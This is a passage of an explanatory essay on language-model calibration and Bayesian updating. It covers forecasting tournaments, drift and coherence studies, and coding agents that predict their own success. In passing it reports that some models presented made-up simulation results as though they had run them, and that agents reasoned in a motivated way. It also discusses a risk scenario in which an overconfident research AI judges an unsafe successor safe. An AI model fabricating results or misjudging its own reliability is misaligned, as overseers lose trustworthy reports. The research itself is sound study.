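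*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed company preprint, reaches a similar conclusion about models, using 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that models add almost no information to a liquid market's price, and that the amount doesn't increase with scale. Superforecasters added much more in the one round with published human forecasts, although a single round is weak evidence about people. Still, a model can lower its Brier score on these questions just by staying closer to the price, without understanding the events any better.

 

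### Tournaments against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, tests AI systems on questions that ten professional forecasters answer at the same time. In spring 2026, developers and Metaculus staff entered 173 bots on 297 questions. The professionals answered 99 of those questions, and the bots did not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten bots that did best on the other questions into one team and the professionals into another.

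A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the difference in log loss. The bots' log loss on these questions was 0.148 higher than the professionals' in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.025 higher in spring 2026.

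In the spring results, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. More cautious forecasts can produce this pattern. If a professional says 95% and a bot says 90%, the professional gains about 5 points if the event happens, and the bot gains about 69 if it doesn't. So the bots may have been less overconfident than the professionals on some questions. They may also have had better information on a few, or been lucky.

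AI systems have also beaten people in an open competition. Bots came first, second and fifth in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, the first of these seasonal contests won by an AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the outcome and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot, laertes, in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, before the contest ended, laertes had 661 points and the best human had 621.

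The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a bot from the company Preseen came third in spring but was 40th partway through the summer contest. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the best in the world. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI forecasters are now nearly as good as the best human forecasters, but says they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes misapply probability.

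### One model or a system of models

Most of the best results come from systems built around models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, also combined several runs.

Combining forecasts can improve calibration without making any single model better calibrated. Suppose three runs give an event a 95%, 90% and 40% chance. Their average, 75%, reflects a disagreement that the first run alone would not show. In the spring comparison, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding many weaker bots made the results worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

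Metaculus also tests single models with the same prompt and a summary of the news. The best of these in spring used GPT-5.1 and reached the top 20 in the bot tournament, but not the top 10. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring Cup, a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among the 54 people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Even these bots had some help with calibration, because their prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

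Specialised systems may not keep their advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are only about six months behind. It also reports that about a year earlier, models did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Their skill at ordinary forecasting questions therefore didn't fully carry over even to closely related ones.

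### Separating calibration from capability

More capable models have lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam and better forecasting scores, but neither trend shows that the models have become better at judging their own uncertainty. On the exam, higher accuracy can explain the average improvement. In forecasting, better information, better resolution and developers' methods for combining forecasts could all have contributed.

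The exam's leaderboard would be more useful if it also gave each model's average confidence on its right answers and on its wrong ones. An average of 85% on both would show that a model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while averages of 80% on right answers and 30% on wrong ones would show that it does.

Researchers could also compare models at equal difficulty by giving each one questions it gets right in about 60% of repeated attempts and measuring its confidence. If confidence were 86% for both strong and weak models, greater capability would not have improved calibration at that level of difficulty. The researchers would need to check accuracy on new attempts, because choosing questions by past failures would repeat the exam's filtering problem.

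The most informative test of forecasting would give successive models the same prompt and information, use one forecast from each, and report reliability and resolution separately. Metaculus already runs single models on about 300 questions a season, but that is too few to measure calibration precisely. If those questions were divided into ten equal groups of 30, chance alone would typically move the observed frequency in a group near 50% by about 9 percentage points. With 3,000 questions, this would fall to about 3 points.

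## Whether language models update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem

A model can forecast well on average and still respond wrongly to new evidence. Researchers can test updating without waiting for real events, because Bayes' theorem determines what a model's new probability should be once the model has given its prior and likelihoods. Log loss, the score that base training minimises, provides a theoretical reason to expect language models to do well on such tests.

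### Why training on prediction could produce Bayesian updating

Suppose a developer trains a network to predict coin tosses. Each training sequence comes from a new coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network receives the tosses one at a time and outputs the probability that the next one will be heads. The developer gives it no explicit information about priors or the possibility that coins are biased.

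Some training sequences begin heads, heads, tails, heads. A coin with chance $p$ of heads produces this opening with probability $p^3(1-p)$. Averaging over all the coins, the opening appears with probability

$$\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{20},$$

and the same opening followed by another head appears with probability

$$\int_0^1 p^4(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{30}.$$

About 3,000 of the 60,000 training sequences therefore begin this way, and about 2,000 of those continue with heads. The network minimizes its log loss after this opening by giving heads a probability of two thirds, which is also the Bayesian answer. After three heads in four tosses, the formula for a uniform prior gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. A network that copied the observed frequency of 75% would have an average log loss of 0.654 on the next toss, compared with 0.637 for the Bayesian forecast.

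The argument works for any collection of tasks. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) gives the general form. If $\tau$ is the task that produces a sequence and $x_{<t}$ is the part of the sequence seen so far, a fully trained predictor $\pi$ gives the next symbol the probability

$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \tau).$$

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) points out that minimising average loss when the task is unknown is the standard problem of Bayesian decision theory. The optimal predictor averages the best predictions for each task, weighting each task by its posterior probability. Training a network to minimise this loss pushes it towards that solution, whether or not its developers intended this.

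Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested whether small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, learn to predict as an exact Bayesian would (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020). They trained the networks on ten prediction tasks, including coin tosses, with sequences of 20 steps. The trained networks' predictions were almost identical to those of an exact Bayesian predictor. A Bayesian predicting coin tosses needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails, so the researchers also looked for something equivalent in the networks' memories. They fitted one mapping from the exact predictor's state to the network's memory and another in the opposite direction, and the mapped states produced nearly the right predictions.

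*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given a few English words with their French translations, for example, a model will translate the next word. Xie and colleagues argue that the model infers what the examples have in common, much as the coin predictor infers a bias. They reproduced in-context learning in networks trained on a small artificial dataset. But the networks' performance depended on the order of the examples, which shouldn't matter to a Bayesian who regards the examples as interchangeable. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this kind of Bayesian account to large models.

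The derivation describes the best possible predictor, and a trained network may fall well short of it because the network is too small to represent it or because training stops too early. Training also does little to determine how the network handles sequences unlike the ones it has seen. As *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains, a Bayes-optimal agent treats an unfamiliar situation as if its uncertainty were known. The coin network, for example, would produce a posterior even for a sequence that didn't come from a coin.

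A language model's prior comes from its training text. If people made up most of the coin-toss sequences in that text, and avoided long streaks when they did, a perfect predictor of the text would rate tails as more likely than heads after five heads in a row. This would be correct Bayesian reasoning about the text, but it would give the wrong probability for a real fair coin.

### Forecasts that drift

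Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't require knowing a model's prior. A Bayesian can't change its own forecast, on average, by imagining more data. After three heads in four tosses, the forecast for heads is 2/3. Suppose the forecaster now makes up a fifth toss using this probability. If the toss is heads, the next forecast is 5/7, and if it is tails, the next forecast is 4/7. The average is

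$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{4}{7} = \frac{2}{3},$$

exactly where it started. A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a martingale. If a model's forecasts drift as it reads its own invented data, it is behaving as if it had learned something when it hadn't.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company halfway through a trial with 100 patients. The company asks a language model to generate results for the remaining 50 and uses them to decide whether to continue. The order of the patients carries no information, but if the model's forecasts drift, the estimated benefit of the drug will depend on how many patients' results the model has already generated.

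The experiments covered six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, though GPT-4 was included in only some of them. In the simplest experiment, each model was given 50 tosses of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and then continued the sequence. For continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of an exact Bayesian, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Departures were more common for continuations of 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

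A second check measured how quickly the models became more certain. A Bayesian's uncertainty about a coin's bias roughly halves each time the number of tosses quadruples. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to this rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but some of the drift could come from small mistakes that build up. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each toss, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues mostly rely on short continuations for this reason, so accumulated mistakes can't easily explain all the failures.

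The conclusion has a deeper problem because, within a single stretch of text, every language model correctly conditions some probability distribution. Any program that gives a probability to each possible next token also gives a probability to every possible text, and its predictions are that distribution conditioned on the text so far. The test shows that the models don't treat the tosses as interchangeable, but a coherent Bayesian who suspected that a person had made up the sequence would fail it too. The drug company still needs a forecaster that ignores the order of its patients, because it knows that the order is irrelevant.

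*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites two other studies that found that order matters. One found that models weigh evidence by its position in the prompt, and the other found that they are Bayesian only on average over different orders.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still visible. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the model's probabilities shouldn't change on average. They drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which reduced drift on all three sets of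 questions they tested, although the training questions came from only one.

Stable probabilities can still be inaccurate. On commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 78% right when asked directly. When it answered repeatedly without the five independent answers, the answers it settled on were right only 50% of the time. Adding the five answers brought accuracy back to 78%, but the expected calibration error was 0.197, compared with 0.107 when the model was asked directly. Fine-tuning and the five answers together reduced the error to 0.067. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that removing drift doesn't guarantee calibration. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer with complete certainty doesn't drift, but it is badly calibrated.

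### Whether larger models update better

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares the change in a model's probabilities with the change required by Bayes' theorem. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The paper measures how likely the model is to name each author before and after this sentence. Separately, it measures how likely the model is to produce the sentence after each author has been named.

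For evidence $x$ and two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$, the expected and observed updates are

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

Bayes' theorem requires the two to be equal. Imran and colleagues call the correlation between them the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient and calculated it over 6,460 cases in ten categories. They tested base models from five families, and the table compares a small and a large model from each.

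| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.0 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.3 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.8 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

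The coefficient rose with model size in every family, except between two GPT-2 models. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. It also rose with scores on all six capability benchmarks, and the relationship was statistically significant for four of them.

The slopes are less impressive. A slope of 1 means that the model's odds move as far as they should on average. For the largest Qwen model, with a slope of 0.482, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 typically multiplies them by about 3. The coefficient doesn't reflect this shortfall because correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would still get a perfect score of 1. Imran and colleagues don't know why every model moved too little, but suspect it has to do with how improbable the evidence sentences were compared with the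 names.

Greater knowledge could also explain part of the rise with model size. A larger model has more information about Jane Austen, so it estimates more accurately both which author suits the sentence and which sentences suit the author. The two estimates would then agree more often because both are closer to the truth. Testing made-up authors, described only in the prompt, would help to separate this effect from better updating.

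The results cover base models with up to about 14 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues note that earlier work found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggest that the earlier measure may have penalised more confident models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, in repeated games. The model's updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small later. Updating may therefore be harder over a long task than on a single piece of evidence.

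### Whether the probabilities obey the axioms

Updating by Bayes' theorem is hard to interpret if the probabilities are already inconsistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested for consistency using 160 items, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applied. For 100 items, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 concerned the conclusions of medical research. For every label, the researchers asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should sum to 1.

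One study compared Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For Qwen, the study used both the probability of "yes" as the next token and a probability the model wrote out.

| Measure of confidence | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs more than 0.1 away | Both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
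| Qwen3.8-27B, written | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |

Qwen's next-token probabilities favored rejecting both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The probabilities it wrote out were much more consistent. Jev did best on average, but its errors were about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

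Jev's developer says it trained the model to make calibrated decisions, so the comparison may reflect training more than general capability. Qwen also ran with its reasoning mode off. The check may be easy for stronger models. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation almost always summed to 1.

Filbry and colleagues ran Dutch book tests on questions about future events. They checked whether the probabilities of exhaustive possibilities summed to 1, whether two descriptions of the same event received the same probability, and whether a broader event received at least as high a probability as a narrower one. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on ten scenarios for each rule.

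For nearly every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half the scenarios when each question came in a separate conversation. When all the related questions came in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. Qwen also broke them less often.

Filbry and colleagues take this to mean that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that persists across conversations. Even within a conversation, good results may not reflect settled beliefs, because a model that can see it has just given an event a 30% probability can get 70% for its negation by subtraction. If asked about the negation first, the model might have said 55%.

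### What reasoning adds

Filbry and colleagues also tested updating over a series of observations, using two games. In a version of Twenty Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The researchers calculated the correct posterior from the model's own estimates of how likely each animal was to produce each answer, so the test measured whether its updates were consistent with those estimates rather than how much it knew about animals. In the other game, ProteinWorld, the model runs experiments to identify a protein from eight invented classes. The prompt gives the prior and all the relevant probability distributions, so there is a single correct posterior.

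Without reasoning, all five models tested became very inaccurate after a few observations in both games. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

Three of the models had a reasoning mode, and turning it on greatly improved their results. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were in arithmetic rather than in how the models applied Bayes' theorem. In Twenty Questions, all three improved, and Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

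In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the posterior, so the usual approach is to estimate it with many random simulations. The models recognised this without being told, but when they could not run code, they sometimes reported made-up results as though they had run the simulations. Given access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and came very close to the correct posterior.

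Reasoning can also make updating worse. A Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict which way further reasoning will move its belief. If a model that starts at 70% usually ends at 85%, and one that starts at 30% usually ends at 15%, the reasoning is reinforcing first impressions. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes measuring this by how well a model's starting belief predicts the change that follows. There was little opportunity for this problem in ProteinWorld because the prompt supplied every number needed to calculate the posteriors. A model that has to judge how strongly a news report supports a forecast can much more easily interpret the report to fit its starting belief.

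### Training models to update

Developers can also train a model to update its beliefs without long reasoning. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this with a method called Bayesian teaching, using a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant has to work out how much the user cares about each feature.

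*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied two trained copies of a model, focusing on versions of Gemma 2 9B. One copy had been trained to imitate the flight recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the mistakes it made when it had little evidence. The other had been trained on the flights that users actually preferred. The first copy matched the ideal assistant's recommendations 84% of the time and the second matched them 69% of the time, while the original model did little better than chance (33%). This measure favours the first copy because it was trained on the ideal assistant's answers.

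By the argument about coin tosses, enough training on users' true choices with log loss should also lead to the Bayesian prediction. In practice it fell well short, as the lower figure shows. True choices are noisier training data, because a user may prefer a flight that nobody could have predicted from the evidence so far. The ideal assistant's answers depend only on information also available to the model, so training on them avoids the problem that arises in distillation when the teacher has already seen the solution.

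Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained probes to read the user's likely preferences from the models' internal activations. The probes found these preferences in the middle layers of both trained copies, more accurately in the one that had learned from the ideal assistant. The researchers also replaced some of these activations with ones that represented a different preference, to test whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. Guessing would score about 50% on this test. The copy trained on the ideal assistant scored 77%, and the other copy scored 52%. So the other copy's activations contained information about the user's preferences, but its recommendations seemed to depend little on that information.

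Next, they used the decoded preferences to calculate the best flight exactly. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by only 2 points for the copy trained on that assistant, but by 9 points for the other copy. The first copy was therefore already choosing nearly as well as its decoded beliefs allowed, and most of its remaining room for improvement was in the beliefs themselves.

The training carried over to new flight conversations. Performance hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the evidence or randomized one of the user's choices, but it fell when they randomized three. All these tests used flight recommendations, and Tsvilodub and colleagues say other tasks are needed to show whether the pattern holds beyond inferring a user's preferences.

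### Coherence, capability and the value of thinking it through

The evidence that coherence grows with capability is mixed. Coherence grew with size among small base models, but better knowledge of the world could explain part of that. GPT-4 drifted more than GPT-3.5 on coin tosses, and GPT-3.5 drifted more than the largest GPT-3 model, possibly because of post-training. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, constantly contradicted itself when researchers read its next-token probabilities. The largest improvements came from letting a model reason, letting it see its earlier answers or training it on Bayesian examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the tests of updating, is older than the leading models on Humanity's Last Exam, so there could be a clear trend among the best systems that these tests missed.

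If a model updates well only when it reasons at length, that partly supports each side. Yudkowsky treats Bayes' theorem as a standard rather than a procedure, so a model that works out a posterior in a thousand words still meets it, just as an accountant can be good at accounting without adding long columns of figures in her head. Models also did this for invented proteins, using a general ability to reason rather than training on that game, which supports his view.

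But in ProteinWorld, the prompt stated the prior, supplied the likelihoods and asked for the posterior. Recognising and applying the formula is a skill, like long division, which fits the sceptics' view that good probabilistic reasoning is one skill among many. Most of an agent's judgements don't come in this form. A coding agent that sees a test fail has to decide whether its own change or an old bug is to blame, and it may do so in half a sentence. Such quick judgements are probably closer to the models' results without reasoning than to their results with it.

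The findings support the claim that capable models can follow Bayes' theorem when they recognise that a problem calls for it and spend the effort. They count against the stronger claim that capability alone makes a model update all its beliefs this way. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the Bayesian ideal has a modest use whether or not models meet it, because a system's departures from it show researchers where to look.

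Inconsistent probabilities are the biggest practical problem when an agent's work is spread over many conversations. An agent might tell one user that a project has a 70% chance of finishing on time and, an hour later, tell another that it has a 50% chance of being late. Each answer could follow careful reasoning, and neither conversation would contain the contradiction. Longer reasoning can't remove it unless the agent has access to its first answer during the second conversation, for example through a record of its probabilities kept outside the model.

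## Whether a capable agent would correct its own overconfidence

A record of an agent's past probabilities would prevent contradictions, and the agent could also use it to correct its overconfidence once outcomes were known. People who study AI risk disagree about whether a capable agent would make this correction without being told to, and about how much it matters.

The first AI systems that can do advanced research on their own, including research on more powerful AI, might cause a disaster without any bad intentions. Such a system might be far too sure that a successor it has designed, or some other new technology, is safe. Checks for deception might not catch this overconfidence. A system that honestly puts the chance of safety at 99% isn't concealing a lower estimate, so researchers who inspect its internals might find nothing wrong.

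Critics of this worry reply that no system could get so far in research without learning from its mistakes. It would have to run many experiments and repeatedly decide which ideas to drop. If it were overconfident about everything, it would notice after a few bad results, as a person would. Correcting this would also take little effort, because the system would only have to lower its initial probabilities. A system that failed to do so would waste time on hopeless projects, making it worse at the research that was supposed to make it dangerous.

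### Why long tasks magnify the error

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and the task fails if any step fails. The agent then completes the task 35% of the time. If it believes each step has a 99% chance, it expects to succeed 90% of the time. An error of 9 percentage points on each step becomes an error of 55 points on the whole task. An agent with these beliefs will start projects it should turn down.

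An error that large is also easy to notice. The agent thinks it has about a 10% chance of failing, but the real chance is 65%, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher failure rate by 6.8. Even if the agent started out 99% sure of its own estimate and gave the true rate only a 1% chance, three failures in a row would raise the probability it gives the true rate to 76%.

Real tasks are easier than this because agents can fix their mistakes. If the agent caught and fixed half of its errors, it would complete the task 60% of the time. It would still be overconfident by 30 percentage points, and it would still discover this quickly if somebody told it which tasks had failed.

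### Where correction could fail

Defenders of the worry accept that an agent could correct itself on any question for which it can collect answers. For example, it could go through a few thousand old medical records and forecast how likely each patient with crushing chest pain was to have a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. It could then recalibrate its forecasts against the test results.

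An agent assessing a new kind of AI system has no records of how often similar designs turned out to be safe, and running the system to find out may itself cause a disaster. The agent could therefore be badly overconfident about research strategy even if it is well calibrated about code.

The agent may also learn more slowly than people do. After four failed projects, an experienced engineer might see that all four depended on the same unreliable supplier. An agent that needs hundreds of examples to find such a pattern would correct its average confidence but stay overconfident about that supplier.

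In other cases, the agent could have checked its judgement but never had a reason to. An agent that plans deliveries might have no record of forecasting how long a damaged port takes to reopen. After an earthquake, dozens of its plans could depend on that one untested estimate.

An agent with an accurate record of its past performance still has to interpret that record. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave agents identical numerical data under different descriptions, in medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents were more likely to reach a positive conclusion when the description made it fit their prior beliefs. A Bayesian's conclusions depend on prior beliefs too, but for some of these agents the description also affected how extensively they searched, which analyses they chose and how they judged the same evidence. An agent that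 reviewed its own failures in this way could attribute each one to bad luck.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Critics of the worry mostly have in mind general overconfidence, meaning estimates that are too high on nearly everything, including questions where the agent sees plenty of outcomes. They concede that a very capable agent might still predict badly where it has little data. Defenders mostly concede that a dangerous agent would notice a general bias, though some doubt that it could remove the bias without harming its other abilities. The two sides still disagree about whether an agent would apply what it learned in one area to another.

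Critics expect a capable agent to correct its own overconfidence, because research requires generalising from a few cases and an agent that is good at research must be able to do this. The evidence on whether calibration transfers between tasks is less encouraging. The volunteers who had calibration training in 1980 improved little on other tasks, and Anthropic's models lost much of their calibration when they moved from trivia to arithmetic.

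A rough correction might be enough, though. Suppose an agent learns that only 90% of its 99% forecasts about code come true, and it is also 99% sure that a new AI design is safe. Nobody knows the right adjustment for the second forecast, but applying the one from code gives a 10% chance of disaster. The project should be stopped at that risk, and also if the true figure is 5% or 50%.

The disagreement also depends on what kind of agent people imagine. Critics imagine one that keeps learning as it works. Most current language models don't change their weights during use, so they would need an outside record of their mistakes. Training could also make overconfidence worse, because reinforcement learning that rewards every step of a successful attempt also rewards careless steps that happened to do no harm. The agent may then learn to act as if its steps were always right. Developers could try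 to fix this, but they have released models with other faults that looked easy to fix.

### Coding agents that predict their own success

Researchers have begun to test how well models predict their own results, mostly on programming tasks, because automated tests can show whether an attempt worked. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had them try. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake.

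More capable models were not generally better at predicting whether they would solve a problem. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to tell which problems they could solve seemed to improve. Neither trend appeared in the Llama or GPT models. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could have solved the whole problem before giving its prediction.

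Another experiment removed that limit and used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could each take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although an agent that learns as it goes should become better calibrated. They gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to complete, but they also gained it, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

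*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set on which an average solution changes 107 lines of code in about four files. One copy of a model attempted the task, and other copies estimated its chance of success. One saw only the task and the existing code, another reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), and a third reviewed the patch with instructions to look for bugs.

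| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted on reviewing the patch | Predicted after looking for bugs | Best Brier score of the three | Brier score for always giving the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

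The last column, calculated from the success rates, shows that an agent would have had a better Brier score than any of the reviewers if it had simply given its overall success rate as its estimate for every task.

In a smaller test, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's, so a preference for their own patches doesn't explain the results. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches higher estimates than Gemini's, but Gemini also gave GPT's patches the higher estimates.

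Looking for bugs helped in some cases because it made the reviewer read more of the code. One failed patch for the Open Library website was supposed to make search results include a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would drop the identifier from the results.

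But telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its confidence about equally on good and bad patches, by 11 and 12 points respectively. Kaddour and colleagues did much better by rescaling the ordinary reviewer's estimates to fit the outcomes, which reduced its expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. They fitted this correction to only 100 tasks, however, so it may work less well on new ones.

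That strongly supports the claim that general overconfidence is easy to correct once somebody has the outcomes. But rescaling doesn't change how the reviewer ranks the patches. Given one patch that worked and one that failed, it put the higher probability on the working patch only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. After correction, it would give most patches a probability near 35%. A user would know to be wary of the agent's work in general, but would have little help telling which patches were likely to fail.

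Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 estimated an average 58% chance of success when a quarter of the work was done and 17% when three quarters was done, which is lower than the actual success rate. Confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the estimates would mislead anyone deciding whether to stop an agent partway through. The Sonnet models showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they judged their own work as they did it, while here a separate copy read the record and looked for signs of confusion.

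Neither paper shows that more capable models are reliably better at predicting their own performance, and the clearest sign of progress comes from a single family of models. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. The agents on SWE-bench Pro also never learned how their earlier attempts had turned out, so those results don't show whether they would use that feedback to correct their self-assessments.

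### Learning from failed contracts

Another experiment by Barkan and colleagues did give models feedback. Each model received nine offers in a row, each to solve one Python problem. If it accepted an offer, it earned $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for a wrong one, then saw the result and its total profit. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them on average, and ran 512 of these nine-offer sequences.

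Some models learned to make better decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much less likely to accept contracts, reaching the ideal acceptance rate of about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. More capable models tended to learn more, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model.

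The successful models made more money mainly by accepting less work, not by becoming much better at telling which problems they could solve. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the problems it can solve and a share $b$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

$$\frac{a-b}{2}$$

dollars. A model that accepts everything makes nothing. If it can tell the two kinds apart even roughly, and accepts 70% of the solvable problems and 30% of the others, it makes 20 cents per contract. It needed no new insight into programming to do this, only a higher standard for saying yes. This is the cheap correction that critics of the worry describe, and the best models managed it after a few failures.

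Yet every model's stated probabilities still averaged above 50%, even after it had failed about half of the problems it tried. Barkan and colleagues attribute the gap between the models' stated confidence and their decisions to risk aversion. In their analysis, the decisions were close to rational given the stated probabilities, if losing a dollar counted for more than winning one. A model that had learned to discount its own stated probabilities would make the same decisions, so the data can't easily separate the two explanations. In either case, an agent can correct its decisions without correcting its stated confidence, which would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

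The models also had a lot of help. The instructions said that an accepted contract that failed was a sign of overconfidence, and told the model to be more careful afterwards. The models saw each result immediately, could still see earlier results, and worked on nearly identical tasks. An agent designing a new technology would have none of these advantages. GPT-4.1 failed to adjust even with this help, which suggests that noticing one's own overconfidence isn't automatic, at least for models of that generation.

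### The first system to try something drastic

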